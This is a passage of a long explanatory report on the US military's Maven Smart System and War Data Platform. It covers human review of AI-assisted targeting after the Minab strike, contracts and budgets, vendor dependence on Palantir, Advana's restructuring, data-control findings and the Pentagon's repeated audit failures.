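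Even so, the evidence from Minab supports the critics. According to the unnamed sources, commanders ignored warnings to save time, staff trusted the software too much, and the specialists most likely to ask about civilians were not involved. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. Officials who praise MSS have mostly cited the number of targets, and have not shown that staff used the time saved to check them.

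Minab is only one case, though, so it cannot show how common such mistakes are. If 1% of the 13,000 targets in Iran were wrong, that would be 130 mistakes. Independent analysts could estimate the true rate by doing the full three-stage assessment on a random sample of strikes. They would also need a comparable sample from before MSS to tell whether the system had made errors more or less common.

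The military could test the quality of human review more directly in an exercise. Organisers could add sites with known civilian uses to a target list and give the list to several teams, some with MSS and some without. They could vary the number of targets and count how many planted mistakes each team caught. If the teams with MSS caught more than the others even when the list was long, the supporters would have a strong case. If they did well with 50 targets but approved almost everything with 1,000, the critics would be right that volume weakens human review.

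Records from real operations would also help. Central Command could compare how long reviewers spent on each target, and how often they rejected recommendations, on quiet and busy days. A falling rejection rate alone would not show that reviewers had become less careful, since the recommendations could have improved. The unpublished Minab investigation might show what the staff who approved the school as a target could see on their screens and how they responded to it.

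### Supplies, readiness and budgets

MSS is also becoming a general system for running the military. Edwards reported that Stanley said in September 2026 that its newer uses included supply chains, budget data and units' readiness to fight. Staff also use it to track where forces are and to run simulations. Croxton (2026) reported in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* that MSS had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data.

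Since 7 July, all Marine Corps units have had to report their activities through the Operational Data Integration Nexus (ODIN), a tool inside MSS, according to *Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool* (Terrill, 2026). Marines used to write situation reports as documents, which each headquarters combined and passed on. They now enter the information in separate fields, and AI tools combine it on a dashboard that commanders can check at any time.

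This should save much retyping and make units easier to compare. Written reports, however, let an officer explain something that does not fit a data field, such as why a unit with enough vehicles still cannot move. The Corps announced ODIN's expected benefits before the tool went into general use, so they had not yet been demonstrated.

The Army has added MSS to its training, including the core course for mid-ranking officers at its Command and General Staff College. The National Guard Bureau also teaches staff to use it with data "from weather to troop locations", according to *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system* (Stenson, 2026). O'Callaghan has discussed using it in disaster relief, where a map of damaged roads, supplies and available helicopters would be as useful as in war.

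The war with Iran showed why the department wanted MSS to do more than targeting. Striking 13,000 targets used up many weapons, and Stanley said the conflict had revealed that the department needed to see more clearly how many munitions it had left. He thought the military was already "really good" at tactical uses of AI but not at connecting its supply data, from early production to the units that use the supplies. His office was working on this so planners could see what they would need to buy now for a war lasting 90, 120 or 180 days.

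## Who controls and pays for the Maven Smart System?

The CDAO, now the Super Intelligence Office, manages the Maven Smart System (MSS) and has funded its main contract. The Army signs the contracts and Palantir supplies the software. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial images, has produced the AI models that recognise objects in them.

In March 2026 Deputy Secretary Stephen Feinberg ordered officials to make MSS a program of record by the end of September, but they have not publicly confirmed meeting the deadline. The department can spend up to $1.275 billion under its main contract with Palantir and has committed about a quarter of that, according to public contract records. For fiscal 2027 it asked Congress for more than $1.5 billion to give more people access to MSS.

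### How the CDAO and the NGA divided Maven

Project Maven began in the office of the under secretary for intelligence. In 2022 the Biden administration split most of it between the NGA and the CDAO. According to CSIS, the NGA took over the imagery work, including the computer-vision models, while the CDAO paid for the MSS licences and managed the functions that deal with text.

The NGA also administered much of the system that the CDAO was paying for. As the "authorizing official" for MSS and its commercial cloud, it decided whether the system was secure enough to run on military networks.

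The NGA's share became a program of record called Maven in 2023, according to a Palantir press release quoted in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). That program is separate from the one Feinberg ordered for MSS in 2026.

Feinberg told the under secretaries for intelligence and for research and engineering to move the administration, oversight and support of MSS from the NGA to a program office in the CDAO. They had 30 days, according to CSIS. The CDAO reports to the research and engineering directorate, which was to take over the security approvals.

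The NGA probably still produces the detection models, since no published part of Feinberg's memo reassigns that work. Katrina Manson, who wrote a book on Project Maven, told DefenseScoop that in theory nothing would change for the agency's own program, but she intended to check. The NGA referred questions about the handover to the Pentagon, which refused to answer them on security grounds.

### Feinberg's order of March 2026

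Feinberg signed the four-page memo on 9 March, nine days after the war with Iran began. He wrote that the new status would provide "stable funding" and let the department develop MSS and connect it across the forces. Reuters revealed the memo later that month in a report that Aaj News carried as *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system, memo says* (2026).

The memo contained almost two dozen instructions, all due by the end of September, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). Besides the handover from the NGA, Feinberg ordered officials to move every MSS contract to an existing Army agreement with Palantir. He let the research and engineering directorate postpone any task that would "negatively impact delivery of MSS capability to the warfighter", which was sensible because commanders were using the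 system every day to plan strikes.

The CDAO may not keep MSS permanently. Feinberg asked Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, for a plan to speed up CJADC2, the department's effort to connect its command-and-control systems. Michael was to consider whether CJADC2 needed a single manager with authority across the department, and whether a new CJADC2 office should become the "permanent home" of MSS. The CDAO was to lead the program until Feinberg approved the plan. Officials also considered an office that would combine MSS with the Edge Data Mesh, the CDAO's service for sharing data between units in the field.

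DefenseScoop asked all 11 combatant commands whether the transition might disrupt their work. Northern Command expected no disruption and Transportation Command had no concerns, but most of the others declined to comment or referred the question to the Pentagon. A former senior defense official suspected that such a quick transfer would leave security flaws. Emelia Probasco, whose research at Georgetown University had covered the development of MSS, called the timetable "aggressive" for a program that had grown so much so quickly.

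### Was the deadline met?

In early August, less than two months before the deadline, a Pentagon official said the department was "continuing to evaluate programmatic options" for command and control at the best value for taxpayers (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director*, 2026). This suggests that officials were still working out how to organise and buy the system. On 22 September, Harper still described the change as one that Feinberg had directed, and the department does not appear to have announced its completion since.

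Feinberg's memo started the process of making MSS a program of record, though some news reports have called it one since the day of the memo. The department put the program in its fiscal 2027 budget request and appointed a director, Colonel Molly Solsbury, although by late November it would not say who held the post. It has not disclosed whether the NGA handed over all its duties, whether officials moved the existing contracts, or whether Michael's directorate used its power to postpone any of the tasks.

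### What a program of record changes

The new status puts MSS in the department's five-year spending plan, so its managers can hire staff and negotiate prices for longer than a year at a time. Congress still has to approve the money each year.

The approved requirement, a formal statement of what the system must do, gives testers and auditors something to measure MSS against. But developers may have to get a requirement changed before they can add a new function, and the soldiers who helped build MSS were used to frequent revisions.

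Cameron Stanley, the head of the CDAO, acknowledged the problem in his written testimony to a House subcommittee in May, saying that traditional programs of record "are built for scale – but they are not built for speed" (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). He said earlier ones had delivered tools that were "obsolete upon arrival". In the same statement, he presented the plan to make MSS a program of record. He offered the Pace-Setting Projects as his remedy for slowness, but MSS is not one of them, and he did not explain how it would avoid the delays he had described.

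Probasco told DefenseScoop that MSS had succeeded partly because it had "very little structure", and that it would not have grown as fast if it had become a program of record earlier. But she saw a practical reason for making it one, because the services do not usually organise training and maintenance for a system until then. This helps explain why MSS had no formal training and too little computing power. She thought the department could have solved these problems without the change, but that "somebody needed to light a fire" under the services.

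The status also makes MSS harder to end. Virginia Burger, an analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said that it put MSS "in as permanent a position as a program can get". A trial ends if nobody renews it, but to end a program of record, officials have to propose removing it from the five-year plan, often after the services have trained staff to use it and given up older tools. Officials could still cancel MSS or change its supplier, but they would have to defend either decision to Congress.

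### The contracts

Palantir developed MSS as a prototype under an "other transaction" agreement. In May 2024 the Army awarded the company a five-year production contract with a ceiling of $480 million. Palantir was the only bidder, according to *W911QX24D0012*, an entry in HigherGov's database of federal contracts. The Army has managed the contract, but the CDAO is listed as its funding office.

| Date | Contract or change | Maximum value |
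|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Main production contract, to May 2029 | $480 million |
| Later in 2024 | Separate contract for licences, support and hardware, to September 2029 | $99.8 million |
| May 2025 | Increase in the main contract | $795 million more, for a total of $1.275 billion |
| 2025 | Army agreement covering Palantir's commercial products, for up to ten years | $10 billion |
| September 2025 | First Marine Corps licence | Not announced |
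| January 2026 | One-year MSS order under the Army agreement | $3.2 million |
| October 2026 | Service-wide Marine Corps licence | Not disclosed |

Adding these values together would give a misleading total. The $10 billion agreement covers many products besides MSS, and because Feinberg ordered the existing MSS contracts to move into it, the total could count the same work twice.

The contract values are also limits on spending. When the department raised the main contract's limit by $795 million, an Army official said that it was preparing for future demand and that "no acquisition decisions have been made", according to DefenseScoop's *‘Growing demand’ sparks DOD to raise Palantir’s Maven contract* (2025). The headline of Maher (2025), *Pentagon surges Palantir Maven Smart System contract spending to more than $1B*, is therefore misleading, because the department had raised only the limit.

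HigherGov gives two figures for the money obligated under the main contract, $293 million and $329 million (23% and 26% of the ceiling), without explaining the difference. Neither figure covers the whole cost of MSS, because some users get their licences through other contracts. The separate 2024 contract, whose terms Defense Daily published, also paid for software support and hardware.

The Army agreement may lower prices. It provides volume discounts and removes resellers' fees, according to the U.S. Army. Other parts of the department can also use it. The Army has not published the discounts, so outsiders cannot tell how much the agreement saves on an MSS licence.

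### The 2027 budget request

The department pays for MSS through a budget line called Mission Command Applications. It planned to spend about $103 million on the line in fiscal 2025 and $240 million in fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027 it requested more than $2 billion, over eight times the fiscal 2026 amount, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026). It plans to ask for more than $1.9 billion in each of the following four years, for a five-year total of at least $9.6 billion.

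More than $1.5 billion of the 2027 request is for wider access to MSS. Another $60 million is for a virtual command centre that people with poor connections can open in a web browser. The budget line also pays for cloud computing, for engineers who connect new data sources, and for other companies to build applications that run on MSS. CSIS's total is higher, at $2.3 billion, because it includes the Joint Fires Network, another battle management system.

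The $1.5 billion would come to about $15,000 for each of the 100,000 people who were using MSS in September 2026, but the money is meant to bring in new users. If MSS reached all three million of the department's personnel, which Stanley told Congress was his ambition, the cost would fall to $500 each. The department has not published a target for 2027, so it is hard to judge whether $1.5 billion is a good price.

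### From five commands to 100,000 users

The May 2024 contract was meant to extend MSS from a small group of testers to thousands of users at five combatant commands. These were Central Command, European Command, Indo-Pacific Command, Northern Command and Transportation Command, according to *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024). Members of the Joint Staff, the officers who advise the secretary and the president, could also use it. By March 2026 every combatant command had the system, according to *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (Bloomberg Government, 2026).

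The NGA's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, reported more than 20,000 active Maven users in May 2025, over twice as many as in January. James Mazol, Michael's deputy, put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 that September, or about 3% of the department's personnel. Palantir says the number doubles every six months, which is roughly right, though at that rate it would have passed 120,000 by September.

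The officials may have counted different groups of people. Whitworth included users of more than 35 software tools, some of whom may have seen Maven's detections in another program. None of the officials explained how often someone had to log in to count as a user.

Mazol linked the growth to the war with Iran, but Stanley told Congress in mid-May that MSS had "over 50 thousand users", about the same as Mazol's figure for January. If Stanley's number was up to date, most of the growth came after the 38 days of American strikes. Headquarters that signed up later may have heard about the system because of the war. Stanley also mentioned a fourfold increase in users, which can't apply to the whole department if both totals are right. He may have meant Central Command, which was running the war.

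A Maven licence does not necessarily mean wide use. When the Marine Corps bought its first one in September 2025, it announced that the contract would give "all Marines" access (U.S. Marine Corps, *Marine Corps partners with Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office*, 2025). But the licence covered only certain commands and organisations, and only on SIPRNet, the secret network (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, 2026). About 5,500 Marines used MSS in the month before a training summit in August 2026.

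Since 1 October everyone in the Marine Corps, including the reserves, has been able to get Maven Smart System (MSS) accounts on any network they are cleared to use. Commands are supposed to choose someone to lead the introduction of MSS. Some Marine headquarters get their accounts through the combatant command they serve, so the price of the Marine Corps' own licence, which is not public, would not cover all Marine use of the system. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon, Palantir and the Marine Corps did not immediately answer questions about the contract's value.

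### Could another company take over?

The Marine Corps describes MSS as "government-owned, contractor-operated" and says that the data and the interfaces through which programs exchange data belong to the department. Stanley has called it "Palantir’s software-as-a-service product". These descriptions are hard to reconcile, since a customer who licenses commercial software does not normally own it. The Marine Corps may have meant that the government owns the installed system and its data. Either way, the department could give its data to another supplier but probably could not give that supplier Palantir's code.

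The detection models are easier to separate from Palantir. The NGA has produced them, and many companies have contributed to Maven. Albon reported that Palantir had agreed to bring other companies' AI into the platform, and in March 2026 Palantir published an example of MSS displaying detections from an outside system. The department has not said who owns the rights to each model, but it would not have to start again on object recognition if it replaced the platform.

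Other companies can build applications under Open DAGIR, the CDAO's plan for buying software in layers. This makes the department less dependent on Palantir for individual tools, but each new tool built to run on MSS is one more that somebody would have to adapt if the platform changed.

The military's own work creates the same problem. European Command worked with the CDAO to turn MSS into its main command-and-control system, replacing an older shared map of its forces. Staff elsewhere can use a Palantir tool called Maven Logic to build AI functions without writing code, but they might have to rebuild these functions if the military switched to another supplier's platform.

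The department does not seem to think that any other company can supply MSS today. It placed the small order of January 2026 with Palantir without competition because it believed that only one company could do the work, according to HigherGov's *W519TC25D0039-W519TC26F0043*. That is close to true by definition for a Palantir product, and it does not rule out another company building a system that does the same job.

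A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that the important question was whether Palantir would try to make MSS the platform on which all other command-and-control software depends. "That would lock them in for a decade," the official said. The official also supported having a central manager for CJADC2 who could set priorities and answer for the results.

Burger was more concerned about influence. She said that Peter Thiel, Palantir's chairman, is close to the vice president and that such ties deserved attention. They may, but she offered no evidence that they affected the decision on MSS, and the Army awarded the main contract in May 2024, under the previous administration. Probasco explained the system's growth more simply, saying that "people like it", though she also thought the new status was good for Palantir's business.

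Officials have been more alert to dependence on a single AI model. After the dispute with Anthropic, Michael said the department would never again be "single-threaded with any one model". Palantir says its software can work with models from different companies. This would help protect the department if it had another dispute with a model supplier, but the department would still depend on Palantir.

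Commissioning an alternative to MSS could also be difficult. The Defense Intelligence Agency planned to have a contractor build ASTRA, an AI system for analysing intelligence, but withdrew its request for bids on 24 July 2026 after Palantir filed a formal protest. Inside Unmanned Systems' *The 30-Year-Old Procurement Law Behind the Pentagon’s Marketplace Push* links the protest to a 1994 law that favours commercial products over custom-built ones. The agency said it withdrew the request so that it could review its buying strategy. ASTRA was not meant to replace MSS, but an official who wanted the government to build its own version of MSS would have to expect a similar challenge.

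The department has the most bargaining power before it commits to a supplier. In a review of other defence programs, GAO found that some had become dependent on one supplier because they had not obtained enough rights to technical data. Officials said that this could raise costs and delay repairs, and that they could do little about it once a program had reached long-term maintenance. In a separate report on buying AI, GAO found that the department's policies did not require it to collect lessons from its purchases, such as which contract terms on data rights had worked.

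The department could test whether Palantir is replaceable by paying a rival to set up one headquarters' targeting and supply work on the rival's platform, using the department's data, and then running both systems in an exercise. The time and money needed to move the work would show how much owning the data helps the department in practice.

### Did replacing "six, eight, ten" systems save money?

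Stanley's claim that MSS replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems is an estimate. In March he said "eight or nine", and in May he told Congress about analysts who moved between "eight disconnected screens". He may have been describing what one person had to look at, rather than systems that the whole department had switched off.

If the Maven Smart System shows data from an older database on a new map, the analyst has one fewer screen to check, but somebody still has to maintain the database. The department saves money only when it can turn off a system, stop paying for its licences and move its support staff to other work.

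According to Stenson, MSS is designed to automate tasks that soldiers used to do on older systems such as the Command Post Computing Environment, software for running a headquarters. The Army did not say in that account whether or when it would stop using the older software. The Marine Corps has not published an estimate of the staff time it saves by filing situation reports in MSS.

MSS may well be worth more than it costs if it lets a small team do work that used to need a large one. But officials have not yet given a figure for savings, and the amount they want to spend on the system is rising steeply. They could settle the question by publishing which systems MSS has replaced, the date each one closed, and what each cost to run in its last full year.

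## What is the War Data Platform, and what became of Advana?

The War Data Platform is the Defense Department's central system for collecting data from its separate databases and supplying it to analysts, applications and AI models. Deputy Secretary Stephen Feinberg created it in January 2026 from the core of Advana, the platform the comptroller's staff had built to help with the department's financial audit. He kept the Advana name for the financial tools. The platform's financial controls passed an independent examination in 2026, but the department as a whole failed its audit that November for the ninth year in a row.

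### Why the Pentagon keeps failing its audit

A financial audit checks whether an organisation has fairly stated what it owns, owes and spends. The Pentagon reports assets of $4.7 trillion, and Congress gave it $1.3 trillion in the fiscal 2025 budget. More than 1,600 auditors worked on that year's accounts. They issued a "disclaimer of opinion", meaning they could not get enough reliable evidence to judge the accounts, according to the Department of War Inspector General's *The FY 2025 DoW Financial Statement Audit Explained* (2026). The disclaimer leaves Congress unable to rely on the figures, though it is not a finding that anyone stole money.

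Much of the trouble comes from old software. Before Advana, staff had to pull data from thousands of business systems, many of which could not exchange it, according to DefenseScoop's *Post-Advana rebrand, Accenture selected for $821M War Data Platform integration deal*. The inspector general counted 297 major systems for financial management alone. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Pentagon fails ninth straight audit despite progress in organising finances* (2026), put the number at 149 and mentioned technology built on 50-year-old code. The two counts probably use different definitions, since the department planned to retire only 39 of the 297 systems by the end of fiscal 2027.

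Because records are kept in so many places, auditors struggle to get a complete list of transactions, which is one of their first steps. They test a sample from that list, and if the list has gaps, the sample may not represent the whole. Staff also adjust the books at the end of each period. The inspector general reported more than $859 billion in adjustments without proper documentation for the last two quarters of fiscal 2025.

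### How Advana worked

In the fiscal 2018 defense authorization act, Congress told the department to build a data repository that would make its business operations easier to see and analyse. The comptroller's office started what became Advana (short for "advancing analytics") in 2019, according to Breaking Defense, and the CDAO took it over in 2022.

The Department of War Inspector General's *Audit of Interface Controls Over the DoW’s Advancing Analytics Repository* (2026) describes how Advana handles data. A source system, such as a supply database, sends its records through an interface, which may be a cloud service, a file transfer or an email. Advana converts the records into a common format and sorts them by type of work, such as finance, logistics or readiness. It divides the data into more than 2,000 categories, each with a data steward who controls who may see it. Dashboards and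 other applications can then read the converted records without connecting to each original system.

Suppose an Army depot orders $50,000 of engine parts from the Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the military services. The Army records a cost in one accounting system, and the agency records a sale in another. The two entries must cancel out in the department's combined accounts, because the money never left the department. But the agency may have recorded only $48,000 because one box had not yet shipped, and the two systems may format the order number differently.

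The platform copies both records and puts them under the same headings: buyer, seller, order number, amount and date. Software pairs them by order number and flags the $2,000 difference. An employee checks the shipping papers, finds out about the late box and corrects the Army's entry. The two entries now cancel out, and an auditor who picks this sale for testing can trace it to both original systems.

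Vincent (2026) reports in *Major changes to Pentagon’s financial auditing strategy hinge on War Data Platform* that Databricks now takes in data from the source systems and Palantir's Foundry reconciles the transactions. Reconciliation shows only that two sets of books agree, so the entries would still match if the parts never arrived but both clerks recorded a full delivery.

### Growth, strain and a cancelled contract

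Officials kept finding uses for Advana well beyond the audit, until it began to "strain under the weight", as Breaking Defense put it. In June 2024 it drew on 437 source systems, only 50 of them financial, from at least 55 organisations in the department and the rest of the government. By May 2025 it held about 65.7 petabytes of data (nearly 66 million gigabytes). The office later said more than 10,000 users could manage the platform's connections to other systems.

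The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton won a five-year contract worth up to $647 million in 2021 to expand the platform. In 2024 the department announced a successor, the Advancing Artificial Intelligence Multiple Award Contract, which would have let it spend up to $15 billion over ten years with a range of companies. The new contract's limit per year was almost 12 times that of the Booz Allen contract. The office published a draft request for bids in November 2024.

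Officials who led the work on Advana were among the senior staff who left the CDAO in early 2025. In July, under the new administration, the department cancelled the draft and put the program on hold.

Advana also failed an examination of its own financial controls for fiscal 2025. A senior official confirmed the "adverse" result to reporters and said staff were fixing the faults, according to DefenseScoop's *Advana updates left out of annual Pentagon financial report*. The department's annual financial report for that year did not mention Advana, although every report from fiscal 2019 to 2024 had discussed it.

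The official attributed the omission to a new federal accounting standard and an effort "to be more concise". Virginia Burger of the Project on Government Oversight thought it pointed to a change in how the department viewed the platform. The department had publicised good results from earlier examinations and dropped the subject in the year the result was bad, though the new standard may well explain why the report was shorter.

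### The split of January 2026

Feinberg divided the Advana program into three in a memo of 9 January 2026, the Department of War's *Transforming Advana to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence and Enhance Auditability* (2026). He wrote that six years of growth had left Advana with a "complex technical and programmatic architecture", which the department had to simplify before it could make full use of AI. Some news reports credit the decision to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who released his AI strategy at the same time, but the memo is on the deputy secretary's letterhead.

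| Program | Task | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|
| War Data Platform | Expand Advana's core data layer and give AI agents and other applications standardised access to data | CDAO |
| Advana for Financial Management | Improve the existing financial tools and use them to get a clean audit | A manager chosen by the comptroller, under a program the CDAO also oversees |
| WDP Application Services | Review Advana's other applications, move them to the new platform and help organisations connect their own | CDAO |

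DefenseScoop described this as returning the financial parts to the comptroller while the research and engineering directorate, which includes the CDAO, kept control of the platform. But the comptroller does not have sole control of the financial parts. Although Feinberg promised the comptroller "the same independence and control as a Service", he also put the CDAO's leaders in charge of overseeing all three programs, and the financial tools depend on data from the War Data Platform.

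The division makes sense for the two main groups of users, since auditors need stable, traceable records by a fixed date and AI developers want new data quickly. Separate teams make it less likely that one job will crowd out the other. Both teams still rely on the same data layer, so a fault there could affect financial accounts and a military planning tool at once.

Feinberg gave the CDAO 30 days to move more staff to the financial program and 60 days to produce a plan for the platform. Within the same 60 days, the office and the comptroller had to review every Advana application and move or drop those that served neither the audit nor another critical purpose. The office had 120 days to document the platform's requirements. Once the platform and the financial program were fully working, it would have 270 days to recommend whether to make them programs of record. Stanley told an audience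 in June that the platform would become a program of record "pretty soon".

The memo also seems to have reversed the office's 2024 decision not to build one integration layer for the whole department. Feinberg put such a layer at the centre of the new platform, and Stanley has described the goal as a "single repository of truth". A central layer makes common definitions easier to enforce but gives an attacker one very valuable target.

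### The contract with Accenture

On 25 June 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of other agencies, chose Accenture Federal Services over four other bidders to integrate the platform's data and software. The order runs for one year, with four optional years, and has a ceiling of $821 million. That is about 27% higher than the ceiling of Booz Allen's five-year contract, but far below the $15 billion the department had once considered.

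HigherGov lists the pricing as "cost plus award fee", which means the government pays the company's costs plus a fee that depends on how well the company performs. The site estimates that the order will employ an average of 897 people. If the department spent the full amount, it would pay about $183,000 per person per year, including overheads and the company's fee.

A former senior defense official criticised the choice in DefenseScoop's *War Data Platform integration plans under scrutiny* (2026). The official said that a new name "on the cover sheet" would not repair a broken program, and neither would hiring another firm of the same type. The official also argued that paying a consultancy's costs rewarded labour over results and conflicted with Trump's Executive Order 14402, which favours fixed prices. At least two former CDAO officials now work for Accenture Federal Services, though there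 is no evidence that they influenced the award.

The Pentagon replied that more than 50 companies had been eligible to compete. It said the first year would mix pricing types and that it would move to fixed prices as the requirements settled. The first task order was supposed to produce measurable results within six months, or by late December if that period began with the award.

Paying a contractor's costs is reasonable when nobody can predict how much work a job will take, as with connecting hundreds of old systems. A company asked for a fixed price would probably charge extra for the risk. But the department had been connecting systems to Advana for more than six years, so it should have had a fair idea of the cost.

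Benjamin Jensen, who studies military AI at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, asked why the department still had no integrated data for military operations after its earlier contracts, and why Accenture would succeed where others had fallen short. The Pentagon described how it had run the competition and what Accenture would deliver, but did not explain what had gone wrong before.

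### Supplying data to AI agents, Maven and GenAI.mil

A language model can't estimate how many missiles of a certain type could reach the Pacific within 30 days unless it has current inventory data. Without a shared platform, a developer building an agent to answer that question for a planner would need permission from each service and a separate connection to each service's records. The developer would also have to learn how the services' counts differ, such as whether they treat missiles under repair as available.

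The War Data Platform is meant to let the developer connect once and get figures that follow one definition, limited to what the planner has permission to see. The CDAO has called data "the ammunition of the future" and presents the platform as the foundation for the department's AI strategy, according to *Accenture Federal Services Wins CDAO Task Order for WDP* (Edwards, 2026). Jensen also saw a need for well-organised data. Without it, he said, the Pentagon relies on poorly structured local data sets and on models rarely tested on national security problems.

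The platform was partly working by August 2026, when it provided data products from more than 700 sources. A "source" may not be equivalent to one of the 437 systems the inspector general counted two years earlier. Stanley said that during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, his office added dozens of new feeds in real time. Commanders said which data they needed, and his staff connected it to the platform and made it available to military applications.

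The Maven Smart System was probably one of those applications, since it was the military's main targeting software in the war. But in the remarks DefenseScoop quoted, Stanley did not name it or quantify how much the new feeds helped.

In August officials said they still had to upgrade the data integration layer, create secure routes between networks and add more infrastructure for classified data. Maven needs these because it runs on classified networks, while many of the records a planner might want, such as maintenance histories, are on unclassified ones.

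Public accounts give the least detail about how the War Data Platform connects to GenAI.mil. Officials have said the platform will support agents across the department, but they do not appear to have published an example of a GenAI.mil agent answering questions from the platform's live data.

### Missing checks on the data

From July 2024 to November 2025, the inspector general's staff examined how Advana received data from its 387 non-financial systems. They tested 20 security controls and found weaknesses in five. These weaknesses affected who could change the connections and whether anyone would notice bad data.

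The CDAO had connected 78 of the systems without a written agreement on each side's responsibilities. Of the 29 people with special rights to change how data moved, 26 had paperwork that did not support their access. Fourteen of them were contractors whose forms listed expiry dates that had passed, one in May 2019.

The office also ran no general check on whether incoming records were in the right format or contained plausible values. When a transfer failed, Advana produced an error message but did not automatically send it to the owner of the source system, who would have to fix the problem.

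Officials attributed the gaps to the loss of many staff and to their belief that the federal requirements did not apply to such a large and complicated system. The deputy under secretary for research and engineering, who replied on the office's behalf, added that the access forms were four years old and that the office had since automated the process. The deputy also said that the owners of the source systems, not the CDAO, were responsible for checking their data. When the Department of War Inspector General published the audit in May 2026, 10 of its 12 recommendations were still unresolved.

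The office's argument about responsibility has some merit, because a central platform can't verify that a warehouse clerk counted correctly. But software can easily detect a missing date or a negative quantity, and the office already ran checks like these on data from financial systems. Users of the three systems that the auditors studied closely had written their own checks, which suggests that such checks were useful and feasible.

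The deputy acknowledged that many source systems contained inaccurate or incomplete data, but rejected a recommendation to warn users with a banner. This decision will matter more as AI agents become common. An experienced logistics officer may know that a certain base always reports late and treat its figures with caution, but an AI model lacks that experience, so the platform would have to attach the warning to the data.

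The harm so far may have been small, because senior leaders' staff could give the auditors only a few examples of leaders who routinely used Advana's non-financial data. Those leaders did use it for decisions that could affect the whole department, on matters such as how long it would take to refill munitions stocks. Still, the shortage of examples is hard to reconcile with Feinberg's description of Advana as a "cornerstone" of the department's use of data.

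### The clean opinion of September 2026

On 3 September 2026, a date given by Newsroom America, the Department of War announced that the War Data Platform had received an "unmodified" SOC 1 Type 2 opinion. A SOC (System and Organization Controls) 1 examination assesses a service provider's controls over work that affects its customers' financial accounts, according to the accounting firm KPMG. According to the software company SAP, a Type 1 report covers how well the provider designed its controls, as of a single date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked throughout a period.

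"Unmodified" means the examiners accepted the controls without reservations. They concluded that the War Data Platform's controls over financial reporting were suitably designed and worked effectively from 17 November 2025 to 30 June 2026.

Such an opinion saves auditors from repeating each other's work. If the Army, the Navy and a dozen agencies keep financial data on one platform, then without a clean report the auditors of each would have to test whether the platform loses or alters records. With one, they can rely on a single examination and do less testing themselves.

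An outside firm reached this result, which was a clear improvement on the adverse opinion for fiscal 2025. But the public has only the department's summary. Officials refused to release the previous year's report because it contained sensitive security details. The period covered also leaves out nearly seven weeks at the start of fiscal 2026 and three months at the end, so auditors would need other evidence for that time.

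A clean SOC 1 opinion on one provider also doesn't mean the department will pass its own audit, because other organisations within it can still lose track of things like spare parts. The Defense Finance and Accounting Service has had favourable results for its civilian payroll service for 13 years in a row, and the department failed every full audit it had during that time.

The clean SOC 1 opinion is consistent with the inspector general's findings because the two examinations covered different data. The SOC 1 examiners looked at controls over financial reporting, while the inspector general excluded financial systems, which accounting firms already audit. The opinion therefore does not assess the readiness, supply and munitions data that military AI agents would use.

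### The ninth failure and the plan for 2028

On 16 November 2026 the department released the results of its fiscal 2026 audit. The department as a whole failed again, but 14 of its 25 separately audited entities passed, up from 11 the year before. Those 14 hold 56% of the department's assets and 86% of its liabilities. This was the first time that entities holding most of the assets had passed. If total assets were still about $4.7 trillion, the other entities held roughly $2 trillion.

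The law requires the whole department to receive a clean audit opinion by 31 December 2028. Jules Hurst, the comptroller, told Vincent that the department could not repair or replace all its old systems in two years. His staff are instead copying data from those systems into the War Data Platform and using Advana for Financial Management to prepare it for the auditors. They identified 70 critical systems that hold most of the financial data and set up regular feeds from them. Reuters reported that officials drew on 61 core systems for the 2026 audit, and that AI tools from Palantir and xAI helped match records and prepare documents.

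The auditors are also moving from mainly testing internal controls, such as the approvals and reviews that should catch mistakes, to a "substantive" approach that tests transactions, balances and documents directly. The platform's clean opinion still helps, because auditors who draw a sample from the platform need to know that no transactions were lost when the data was imported.

Hurst also plans to combine the 25 opinions into eight, and a private accounting firm is taking over the audit from the inspector general. His first target is a clean opinion for fiscal 2027 on the defense working capital fund, which covers business-like activities such as selling parts and transport to the military services. The Navy's working capital fund received a disclaimer in fiscal 2024 and no opinion in 2025, when it was halfway through a two-year audit.

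The department could reach its goal without fixing everything that caused the earlier failures. The Department of War Inspector General found 26 "material weaknesses" in fiscal 2025, meaning faults serious enough to let large errors go unnoticed. Hurst still wants to correct them eventually, but he will put the accuracy of the data first until 2028. The inspector general warned that the new method would require more work from auditors and staff and would not necessarily fix the weaknesses. Without better controls, the department might have to repeat much of that work every year to keep a clean opinion.

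Some of the work also has little to do with software. The department's physical property, from ammunition to buildings, accounts for $1.3 trillion of its assets, and auditors will have to visit all its significant installations to count stock and check its condition. If the platform lists 500 engines at a depot and the auditors find 480, staff still have to work out what happened to the other 20. In some cases there is no record to copy, as the inspector general found that the department had not entered some assets of the Joint Strike Fighter program, which produces the F-35, in its official property system.

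## How are these systems tested, and who answers for their mistakes?

Under the Defense Department's rules, a person answers for what a military AI system does, usually whoever used its output or ordered others to act on it. The rules are much less specific about how well a system must work before the military uses it. The CDAO wrote guidance on testing AI, but by February 2026 it had filled only three of its ten posts for overseeing responsible use. In 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also cut the Pentagon's independent test office by about half.

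### The ethical principles of 2020

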